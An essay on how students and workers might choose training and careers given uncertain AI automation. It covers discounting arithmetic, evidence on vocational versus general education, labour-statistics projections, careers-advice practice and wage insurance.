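The answer depends on how much warning people get. In a May 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Todd imagined AI that can do 0.5 percent of a job one year and eight times as much each year after that, so the share rises to 4 percent, then 32 percent, then practically everything. Somebody who waited until AI could do a third of the job would have about six months before it could do nearly all of it. Employers would probably take longer than that to reorganise, but a plan to switch later is little use if retraining takes three years and the warning comes one year ahead.

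A fallback career also has to be safer from automation than the original one. Translators who hoped to fall back on other language work found that machine translation threatened those jobs too. A computing student who keeps open the options of data analysis, accounting and technical writing has little protection against AI that can do all three.

### Why long training is riskier

Suppose training leads to a job that pays a fixed amount more each year than the alternative. The extra pay starts after T years, and a person discounts future income at 3 percent a year. If the career never ended, the extra pay would be worth an amount proportional to

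e^(−0.03T) / 0.03.

Now add a 5 percent chance each year, starting when training starts, that AI permanently ends the extra pay. This has the same effect as raising the discount rate to 8 percent, so the value becomes proportional to

e^(−0.08T) / 0.08.

Assuming an endless career simplifies the formulas but exaggerates the loss, because it includes income that nobody would live to earn. The last column of the table corrects for this by using a career that starts with training at 18 and ends with retirement at 67.

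| Years before the extra pay starts | Value lost, endless career | Value lost, retirement at 67 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 13 | 80% | 72% |

Much of the loss comes from the risk itself and would affect even somebody who needed no training, but long training makes it worse. The chance that the extra pay disappears before the person has earned any of it is 18 percent after four years of training and 48 percent after 13, about how long an American medical specialist trains after leaving school. If the person retires at 67 and faces no AI risk, extra pay that starts after 13 years must be about 1.5 times as large as extra pay that starts after four years to be worth the same. With the 5 percent annual risk, it must be 2.1 times as large.

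The comparison changes if the two careers face different risks. If licensing rules and work with patients keep a doctor's yearly risk to 2 percent, while a graduate in an office faces 5 percent, the same extra pay is worth about as much to the doctor after 13 years as to the graduate after four. A student therefore has reason to consider what protects an occupation as well as how long it takes to enter. Assuming a constant yearly risk is also a simplification. Someone who expects little to change before 2040 and a great deal to change afterward has even more reason to prefer a short course that pays off before then.

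*How not to lose your job to AI* (Todd, 80,000 Hours, 2025) recommends caution about starting long training such as a PhD or a medical degree. It makes exceptions for people who can do useful work while they study, who expect slower progress in AI or who lack good alternatives. It does not advise against a year or two of training, and it says finishing college is still worthwhile for most people. The arithmetic supports this advice in general, but medicine may be at less risk than the jobs a would-be doctor would otherwise take.

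### Are general skills safer than specific ones?

People often recommend general skills because nobody knows which specific ones will last. The main evidence comes from *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2015), which uses surveys from the 1990s to compare men with an academic education to men who had trained for particular occupations.

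In 11 countries with large vocational systems, men with a general education started out 6.9 percentage points less likely to have a job than men with a vocational education. The gap shrank by 2.1 points with every ten years of age, so they caught up at about 49, or about 54 after adjusting for literacy. The pattern was strongest in Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, where many young people train as apprentices. It did not appear in the United States or three other countries with little vocational schooling, though people there may not know which kind of education they had.

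Hanushek and colleagues used data on 118,604 German men in 2006 to test whether vocational workers leave work earlier because their jobs wear them out. The result hardly changed when they excluded occupations in which most workers often stand or often carry heavy loads. But they compared men of different ages at one time, so the differences reflect ageing only if today's younger workers will come to resemble today's older ones.

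They also estimated lifetime earnings in the three apprenticeship countries, discounted at 3 percent. The last column shows the discount rate at which the two kinds of education would be worth the same. Above that rate, vocational education is worth more, because its advantage comes early.

| Country | Higher lifetime earnings | Break-even discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | General education, by 24% | 9.6% |
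| Denmark | General education, by 6% | 5.4% |
| Switzerland | Vocational education, by 8% | 1.0% |

Hanushek and colleagues suggest that general education was worth less in Switzerland because its economy grew and changed more slowly. Three countries are too few to establish that. The lifetime figures also rely on differences in early employment, which are harder to attribute to education than how those differences change with age.

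Uncertainty about AI can weaken the case for general education even if general skills do last longer, because an advantage that arrives at age 50 counts for less when nobody knows what work will look like by then. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that the earnings difference between people with general and vocational education disappears for good. As in the training example, this raises the discount rate from 3 to 8 percent. General education would still be worth more in Germany, but vocational education would be worth more in Denmark, as it already is in Switzerland.

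Evidence from Finland is more favourable to vocational education. Silliman and Virtanen (2022) compared applicants just above and just below the admission cut-offs, who were otherwise very similar. Admission to the vocational track raised applicants' income, and the benefit lasted at least into their mid-thirties. It did not make them more likely to end up in jobs at risk from automation or offshoring. On average, Finns admitted to the general track overtake vocational students in income at 27 or 28 and earn €4,000 a year more by 33, according to VoxEU's *Access vocational education can boost income over long term*, but the two tracks attract different students, so these averages don't isolate the effect of vocational education.

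The Finnish comparison is fairer, but it doesn't cover the ages at which Hanushek and colleagues found vocational workers falling behind in employment. Silliman and Virtanen project that the lifetime benefit is unlikely to turn negative before retirement. Their result also applies to students near the cut-offs, so a student with top marks who could study almost anything can't learn much from it.

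Both studies cover workers who had not yet faced language models. General education teaches people to read, write and reason from broad knowledge, which these models do well. In American payroll data, young people in office jobs exposed to AI have already fallen behind. General skills may still help people learn new work, but a degree that teaches only what a chatbot can do offers less protection than the older evidence suggests.

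### Earning, saving and enjoying the work

Earning while learning helps because the pay arrives before anything can go wrong. If an apprentice earns $30,000 a year for four years while a student borrows $10,000 a year, the apprentice is $160,000 ahead when they qualify. At the 2024 American medians of about $80,000 for people with bachelor's degrees and $62,000 for electricians, the student would need about nine years of work to catch up, ignoring tax and interest. If the graduate's extra pay carries a 5 percent yearly risk of ending from the day they qualify, it has about a 64 percent chance of lasting that long. However, apprentices in Denmark, Germany and Switzerland found jobs easily when young but were less likely to have one later in life.

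Saving more is useful in all three futures, because the money can pay for retraining, a long job search or an early retirement, and saving doesn't require predicting which occupation will shrink. If change is slow, the saver still has the money. Ignoring interest, a person who saves 10 percent of their pay and spends the rest needs nine years to put aside a year's living costs, while one who saves 20 percent needs four. Savings of that size would have covered much of the average loss for the Swedish workers in declining occupations described earlier, but not the larger losses of the lowest-paid, who would have found it hardest to save.

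Choosing work you would value whatever AI does is useful advice. In the career example, suppose somebody likes the trade enough to add 20 points to its payoff in every future. The trade's largest regret becomes 20, the lowest of the three, and it has the highest expected payoff if broad replacement is more than 17 percent likely. A person usually knows more about what they enjoy than about what AI will do, so the 20 points is one of the more reliable numbers in the table. There is also some evidence for this advice, since Silliman and Virtanen found that vocational education raised income more for people who preferred it. However, enjoying a job doesn't provide an income, and a person who loses the job loses the enjoyment too.

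### Staying ahead of the machines

80,000 Hours recommends a more active approach, which it calls riding the wave. As AI improves, people should keep moving to whatever it still can't do. They should look for skills that are hard for AI, become more useful as AI spreads, produce things customers would buy much more of, and take other people a long time to learn. Examples include using AI to solve real problems, managing people, getting policies through government and doing complex physical work. 80,000 Hours also suggests working for small, growing organisations, where beginners do less routine work.

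The organisation's history partly supports this. About ten years earlier, it recommended learning to code, shortly before demand rose sharply, and it now calls the outlook for coding much more uncertain. Somebody who followed both pieces of advice could have done very well, but only if they noticed the change in time and had other skills to move to.

This approach also relies on forecasts more than it appears to, because a person choosing skills that are hard for AI has to predict which skills will remain hard for it. 80,000 Hours notes that Frey and Osborne were wrong about social and creative work. Its 2025 article favoured long, messy projects, partly because AI could then manage only about an hour's worth of software work at a time. In the podcast a year later, Todd described AI as very good at software tasks that take several hours.

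*Should 80,000 Hours rebrand to 10,000 Hours max*, an April Fools' post, makes fun of a tension in the organisation's advice. 80,000 Hours recommends careers in AI safety because powerful AI may arrive soon, but if it does, those careers may be short. The organisation accepts that by focusing on AI it is "taking a bet" that may fail. The bet is about doing good, and a person can sensibly accept a short career for that reason, but somebody who mainly wants a secure income should give the advice less weight. Critics have also complained that 80,000 Hours offers little concrete help with backup plans, which matters because many of the jobs it recommends are very competitive.

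Todd doubts that people need to find work that will still exist in 40 years. He reasons that by then either AI will have caused a catastrophe or society will be rich enough to meet everyone's material needs. He concedes that inequality could grow, but thinks ordinary people would be worse off than now only if it became extreme, with almost no redistribution. He may be right, but no individual can arrange that redistribution, and somebody with no savings would suffer most if he were wrong.

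### A school-leaver

An 18-year-old has the most time for things to change and the most time to adapt. They only need to choose the next year or two for now, not a whole career. They should favour a first step that teaches them something and that they can abandon without losing much. *Option Value and Transitions in a Model of Postsecondary Education* describes two-year colleges as such a step, since they are a cheaper way to start and students can move to a four-year college if it goes well. It estimates that closing the academic two-year colleges would reduce total enrolment by 6 percent.

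Todd advises against telling a student who could become a consultant to become a plumber instead, because the pay gap is large and could take many years to close. For someone already torn between college and a trade, he thinks AI strengthens the case for the trade. This fits the Finnish results, which also concern people near the dividing line.

### A mid-career worker

Retraining costs established workers more, and they have less time to benefit from it. Suppose a 45-year-old earning $60,000 gives up work for a two-year course. With the same 3 percent discount rate and 5 percent yearly risk, the new job would have to pay about $14,000 a year more than the old one to make up for the lost pay by age 67. A 25-year-old who gives up $35,000 a year would need about $7,000 a year more.

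Losing a job late in a career can do lasting damage. Hanushek and colleagues compared Austrian men aged 35 to 55 whose workplaces closed in the 1980s with similar men who kept their jobs. Over the next ten years, employment among the displaced white-collar workers was about 20 percent lower for those under 50 and 26 percent lower for those over 50. Blue-collar workers lost less employment than white-collar workers if they were under 50, but more if they were older. Hanushek and colleagues take this as a sign that vocational skills had lost value, but they had to use blue-collar work as a rough stand-in for vocational education.

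For most people in mid-career, the sensible choice is to stay in their job while preparing to lose it. They can learn new skills in the evenings or at their employer's expense, move towards the parts of their job that machines do badly, and save. If they are laid off, they can take a full-time course without giving up a salary and use their savings to pay for it. Somebody over 50 in a narrow manual occupation has more reason to start early, because the Austrian results suggest that finding another job would be especially hard.

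### Someone without savings

In the career example, a bad result is merely disappointing. For somebody with no savings or family to fall back on, it could mean eviction or a debt they can't repay. Lowering the payoffs under broad replacement from 20 to −40 for specialist training and from 40 to 0 for the degree accounts for this. The trade course stays at 50 because it requires no large loan. It now has the smallest maximum regret, and it has the highest expected payoff once broad replacement is more than about 26 percent likely, compared with 64 percent before.

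A poorer student has good reason to be more cautious than a richer one with the same views about AI. They should look first for training that pays a wage or that an employer funds, and for courses short enough that leaving would not ruin them. If they borrow, a loan whose repayments fall when their income falls is much safer than one with fixed repayments. If a long course came with a full scholarship and a living allowance, they could take nearly the same risks as the richer student.

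## What should responsible career guidance say?

A counsellor can ask about a student's savings, family and interests before recommending anything, while computer scientists speaking on stage and chief executives talking to journalists advise far more people without being able to ask. Most of the bad advice of the past decade came from a few habits that any of these advisers could change.

### What advisers owe their listeners

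Gans thinks Hinton's mistake in 2016 is common among scientists, who often take the things they know and "extrapolate those into calls for action that ...". Gans and his co-authors were more careful in their own book, which named five roles in medical imaging that people would keep in the short and medium term, such as choosing the image and overruling the machine, but left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill them. Researchers who forecast what machines will do should not go on to give career advice unless they have studied the occupation that closely. If Hinton had said only that AI would soon read scans better than people, he would still have been too early for most scans, but he would not have told anyone to give up radiology.

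Someone can expect AI to become very good at a job without expecting it to replace everyone who does that job. On the *Software Developers* page of Metaculus, a forecasting website, people predict how developer employment in 2027, 2030 and 2035 will compare with 2025. One forecaster, Adonis da Silva, thinks AI may be "awesome at software development in two years" without taking over all developers' jobs.

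Advice also needs dates and probabilities. People could check Hinton's 2016 forecast because he gave a time frame, but his advice about computing is harder to check. TNW's *DeepMind’s Hassabis says a STEM degree makes you 10x better with AI* reports that in December 2025 Hinton said mid-level programming wouldn't be a career "for much longer", but that a computer science degree would stay useful "for quite a long time". A student can't tell whether "quite a long time" covers four years of study or forty years of work. Even a date isn't enough without a probability, as the truck-driving scenarios for 2030 showed.

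Statements about what AI can do today have a similar weakness. The Irish Times wrote in the summary of *Given AI, should students avoid studying computer science?* (November 2026) that vibe coding, or having AI write software from plain-language requests, "does not produce code that is safe, secure, and production-ready". But a student who starts a four-year degree in 2027 needs to know what AI will produce in 2031.

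Advisers should name the exact occupation. Doing so would have prevented the headlines about three million truckers, most of whom didn't drive the long highway routes at risk. Handel gives accountants as another example in his study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Software may replace those who mainly prepare tax returns and leave others unaffected, so "avoid accounting" is poor advice even if the forecast about tax software is right.

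An adviser should also say in advance what would change the advice. Supporters of learning to code could have said in 2013 that they would reconsider if job advertisements for programmers fell for a year. That condition would have been met by early 2023, in time to warn students who were about to enrol. Some advisers do look again, such as Casey Kennington, a computer scientist at Boise State University, who in March 2026 revisited the view his department had held in July 2025. In *More AI means More Computer Science*, Kennington (2026) acknowledged that AI had become even more capable and seemed to be the future of software development, though his title shows that he is still optimistic about computer science.

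Kennington teaches computing, so his students should know that he has a stake in the answer. So does Elizabeth Mynatt, the computing dean interviewed in Northeastern University's *With AI turning the tech world upside down*, which includes the claim that, in some respects, there has "never been a better" time to enter the field. Ng's newsletter, *Learn the Language of Software*, says almost the same about starting to code, and his companies sell programming courses. Both claims may be right. But quotations often circulate without the speaker's job title, so people with something to sell should point listeners to figures from someone who has nothing to gain. Independent figures would have helped BloomTech's students, who relied on the school's inflated placement rates.

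### How official services handle AI

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has a formal procedure for deciding when to adjust its employment projections for AI, described in its slides *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. Staff use exposure scores to choose which occupations to investigate, then read the research and interview experts. They adjust a projection only if they find convincing evidence of a change.

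Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, explain how this worked for particular occupations.

| Occupation | Period | Projection | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographic process workers | 2004–14 | −23.6% | Digital cameras were already replacing film |
| Truck drivers | 2010s | No adjustment | Effects of driverless trucks too uncertain and probably distant |
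| Car damage appraisers | 2023–33 | −9.2% | Software can assess damage from photographs |
| Personal financial advisers | 2023–33 | +17.1% | Older clients rarely use automated advice |
| Software developers | 2023–33 | +17.9% | Demand for software should outweigh productivity gains |

Film processing is a partial counterexample to Frey and Osborne's complaint that the Bureau's projections lag behind technology, because the Bureau predicted a decline before one appeared in its historical data. But employment fell 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800, nearly three times the projected decline. The Bureau could also already see digital cameras replacing film, an advantage it lacks with AI.

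The falling projections for software developers give the complaint more support. BHEF's *What Occupational Trends and Jobs Are Expected to See the Most Growth* gives projected growth of 26 percent by 2032, and the next projection was 17.9 percent by 2033. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives 16 percent by 2034, under the label "Bright Outlook", and the latest projection is 10 percent by 2035. The Bureau used to expect 1,995,700 developers in 2033 and now expects 1,892,600 in 2035, about 100,000 fewer.

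If each projection used all the evidence available, the next revision would be as likely to go up as down. Three downward revisions in a row would then happen one time in eight, so they only hint that the Bureau is adjusting too slowly. Machovec and colleagues wrote that there was "no clear evidence" that productivity gains would outweigh demand for developers. There was also no clear evidence that demand would outweigh productivity gains, but the Bureau's rules require stronger proof to project a decline than to project that a trend will continue.

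BLS warns in its technical notes that its methods don't suit rapid change. It also assumes full employment in the final year of every projection, so its figures could never show AI causing mass unemployment.

A student is unlikely to see any of this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' career profile, *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, gives growth of 10 percent, "much faster than average", without a range, and its discussion of the outlook mentions AI only as a source of demand. Since August 2026, the student has also been able to look up the Bureau's exposure category, which is based partly on records of how people use Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. That category isn't a forecast, so the student has two official ratings and no good way to combine them. The Bureau could fix much of this by publishing a second projection that assumes faster progress and putting its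 warning on the career profiles.

In England, young people get careers advice mainly through schools and colleges. The government updated the rules for this advice in 2026. CDI's *DfE publishes updated statutory guidance for careers provision* (2026), a summary from the professional body for careers advisers, covers changes to work experience, inspection and qualifications but does not mention AI. Face-to-face advice for adults moved to the Department for Work and Pensions in October 2026, according to the National Careers Service's *How the service is changing*. The department also pays unemployment benefits, so it has a reason to prefer that people find work quickly rather than take a long course.

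British advisers who look for help with AI find mostly reassurance. Careerpilot's *AI career guide for advisers* (2026) includes software developer in a list of AI-related jobs that it expects to grow. In *The impact of AI on making early career decisions* (May 2025), Kirstin Burke, a careers adviser at Manchester Metropolitan University, discussed copywriting, graphic design, law, software development and translation, and wrote that some roles will change, "but they won't disappear". That promises very little, since American telemarketing lost half its jobs in five years without disappearing. Burke also warned that entry-level roles may shrink, which matters much more to a student.

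The OECD is sceptical that AI has harmed young workers so far. Its *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026) points out that young people's prospects began to worsen before large language models arrived, and its 2026 employment report says the models' role so far "appears to be limited". Advisers can use this to correct the belief that AI explains every rejected application, but a judgement about the past doesn't give students the forecast they need when choosing a degree.

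### Does career guidance help?

Teenagers who take part in career activities tend to do better at work later. The OECD's *Indicators of teenage career readiness* draws on studies that followed young people over time in several countries. It identifies 11 aspects of how teenagers explore, experience and think about work that are linked to better outcomes. *The State of Global Teenage Career Preparation*, also from the OECD, adds that contact with employers is especially valuable and that too few students get it.

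These are correlations. A teenager who visits three workplaces may have ambitious parents or a well-run school, and might have done well without the visits. To measure the effect of guidance, researchers would have to offer it to some students at random and compare their careers with those of the rest. The German experiment on automation assigned information at random, but it mainly measured intentions.

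The case for guidance is strongest where students lack basic information. The OECD report found that students' education plans depend more on social background than on academic performance, and that disadvantaged students are particularly confused about how to reach the jobs they want. Advisers don't need forecasts to explain which qualifications a job requires.

Many young people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT for career advice. The Nuffield Foundation's *Report calls for better evidence on the use of AI* describes a review that warns of decisions based on biased or inaccurate information. The review recommends that every young person have access to a human adviser, and that advisers ask suppliers of digital tools for proof that the tools work. It would be reasonable to ask for proof that human guidance works too.

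### Rewriting a piece of advice

Take the claim that there has never been a better time to join computer science. An adviser at an American university could instead tell someone applying in late 2026:

> Computing is a good choice if you would enjoy it and your alternative is a typical degree. If you would be just as happy in mechanical engineering, that is the better choice. In 2024, young computer science graduates earned about $87,000, compared with $58,000 for graduates in all subjects. But you would graduate in 2031, and by then AI may do much more of a beginner's work. A reasonable guess is a 35 percent chance that pay and hiring are about as good as in 2024, a 40 percent chance that jobs are scarce and typical pay is nearer $60,000, and a 25 percent chance that few firms hire beginners and most graduates do other work for about $45,000. Compared with engineering, computing could leave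 you $33,000 a year worse off in the third case, until you find something better, and about $9,000 a year better off in the first. You should be able to judge this better in spring 2029, before your third year. If fewer than half of the previous year's computing graduates here found work that needs a degree, switching would be worth considering. This university earns tuition from computing students, so it would be sensible to check these figures elsewhere.

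The probabilities and the two lower salaries are guesses, and the comparison assumes that engineers earn $78,000. Under these assumptions, average pay in computing is about $66,000, which is more than a typical graduate earns but less than an engineer does. The recommendation stays the same if the chance of the best outcome is anywhere between about 12 and 73 percent, provided the two worse outcomes keep the same relative odds.

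Its main weakness is that it holds pay in other subjects constant. AI that could replace young programmers would probably hurt many other graduates too, which would make computing look better by comparison.

Some graduates have already experienced the middle outcome. Hollingsworth and Forster describe Jack Zemke, who sent out hundreds of applications before he graduated from Tulane University and was thinking of moving back in with his parents. He met an employee of a civil engineering firm at a conference, spent a year there promoting AI, and then joined a start-up. A student with savings can get through a search like that more easily than one with rent due, so the adviser should ask about money before giving both the same advice.

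### Clear answers and honest ranges

Neither Burke nor the OECD shows that giving students honest ranges harms them, though some people would rather give one clear answer. Burke reports that many students suffer from "decision paralysis", unsure whether to keep their original plans or look for something "AI-proof", and a list of percentages could make this worse. The OECD also finds that teenagers who are uncertain about their careers tend to have poorer employment outcomes later. But Burke partly blames the paralysis on constant headlines about AI replacing jobs, many of which are confident predictions.

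The argument against confident answers is that the people who give them rarely suffer when they are wrong. Hinton won a Nobel prize eight years after telling people to stop training radiologists, while a student who believed him may have given up a well-paid career. Vague answers are just as safe for the people who give them. SPHS Careers' *AI and the future of work*, a British school's careers page, tells students that "no one knows exactly how AI will shape our future" and that they should stay curious, informed and adaptable. This is true, but it applies equally to a future plumber and a future translator, so it can't help anyone choose between the two jobs.

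Advisers can be both clear and honest, because an uncertain forecast can still support a firm recommendation about the next step. They should give that recommendation first and the forecast's range after it, so that a student who stops reading early still has something to act on. Burke similarly suggests that students concentrate on their next step instead of planning a whole career. Governments have more reason than counsellors to publish the full range, because many students may follow the same official forecast.

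### Who should carry the risk?

Even excellent advice leaves some people in occupations that collapse. Many economists and politicians would therefore rather protect workers after a job disappears than expect 18-year-olds to predict which jobs will. A government could make up part of the lost wages when someone has to take a worse-paid job, make retraining cheap, or support people's incomes while they look for work.

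In normal times this protection could be inexpensive. Suppose 9 percent of workers are in occupations that decline steeply, and each loses 5 percent of their earnings, the high end of the Swedish study's range for average losses. Replacing the whole loss would cost 0.45 percent of everyone's pay (0.09 × 0.05), or $225 a year for someone who earns $50,000. The protection would not require anyone to predict which occupations will shrink, and it would also cover the lowest-paid workers, who find it hardest to save.

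The cost of insuring workers against lost earnings rises quickly if AI affects many occupations at once. If 40 percent of workers lost 15 percent of their earnings, full compensation would cost 6 percent of all pay, or $3,000 a year for someone earning $50,000. Insurance works best when a few people have losses and many others can pay for them. Generous compensation would also weaken people's reasons to avoid an occupation that is clearly shrinking.

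The evidence on whether public support reduces the damage is mixed. Sweden spent heavily on support, but average losses there were similar to those in the United States, and the support didn't prevent the most serious harm, the higher risk of death. Cheap retraining would remove one obstacle, since many workers in the German experiment said they hadn't trained because of the cost or a lack of employer support. But the record of American retraining programmes shows that even a cheap course doesn't help if it doesn't lead to a job.

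Support also has to reach people who can't move to where the jobs are. The OECD (2026) recommends retraining, job-search help and income support for struggling regions. It also wants governments to expand good jobs there, because housing costs, childcare and family ties keep many people from leaving.

Collective protection such as insurance can replace some of the income of a translator whose work disappears, but it can't give back the years spent training. A student choosing a degree in 2026 also can't count on benefits that no legislature has approved. An adviser should find out what help that student could get after losing a job, and suggest shorter or cheaper training if the answer is very little.
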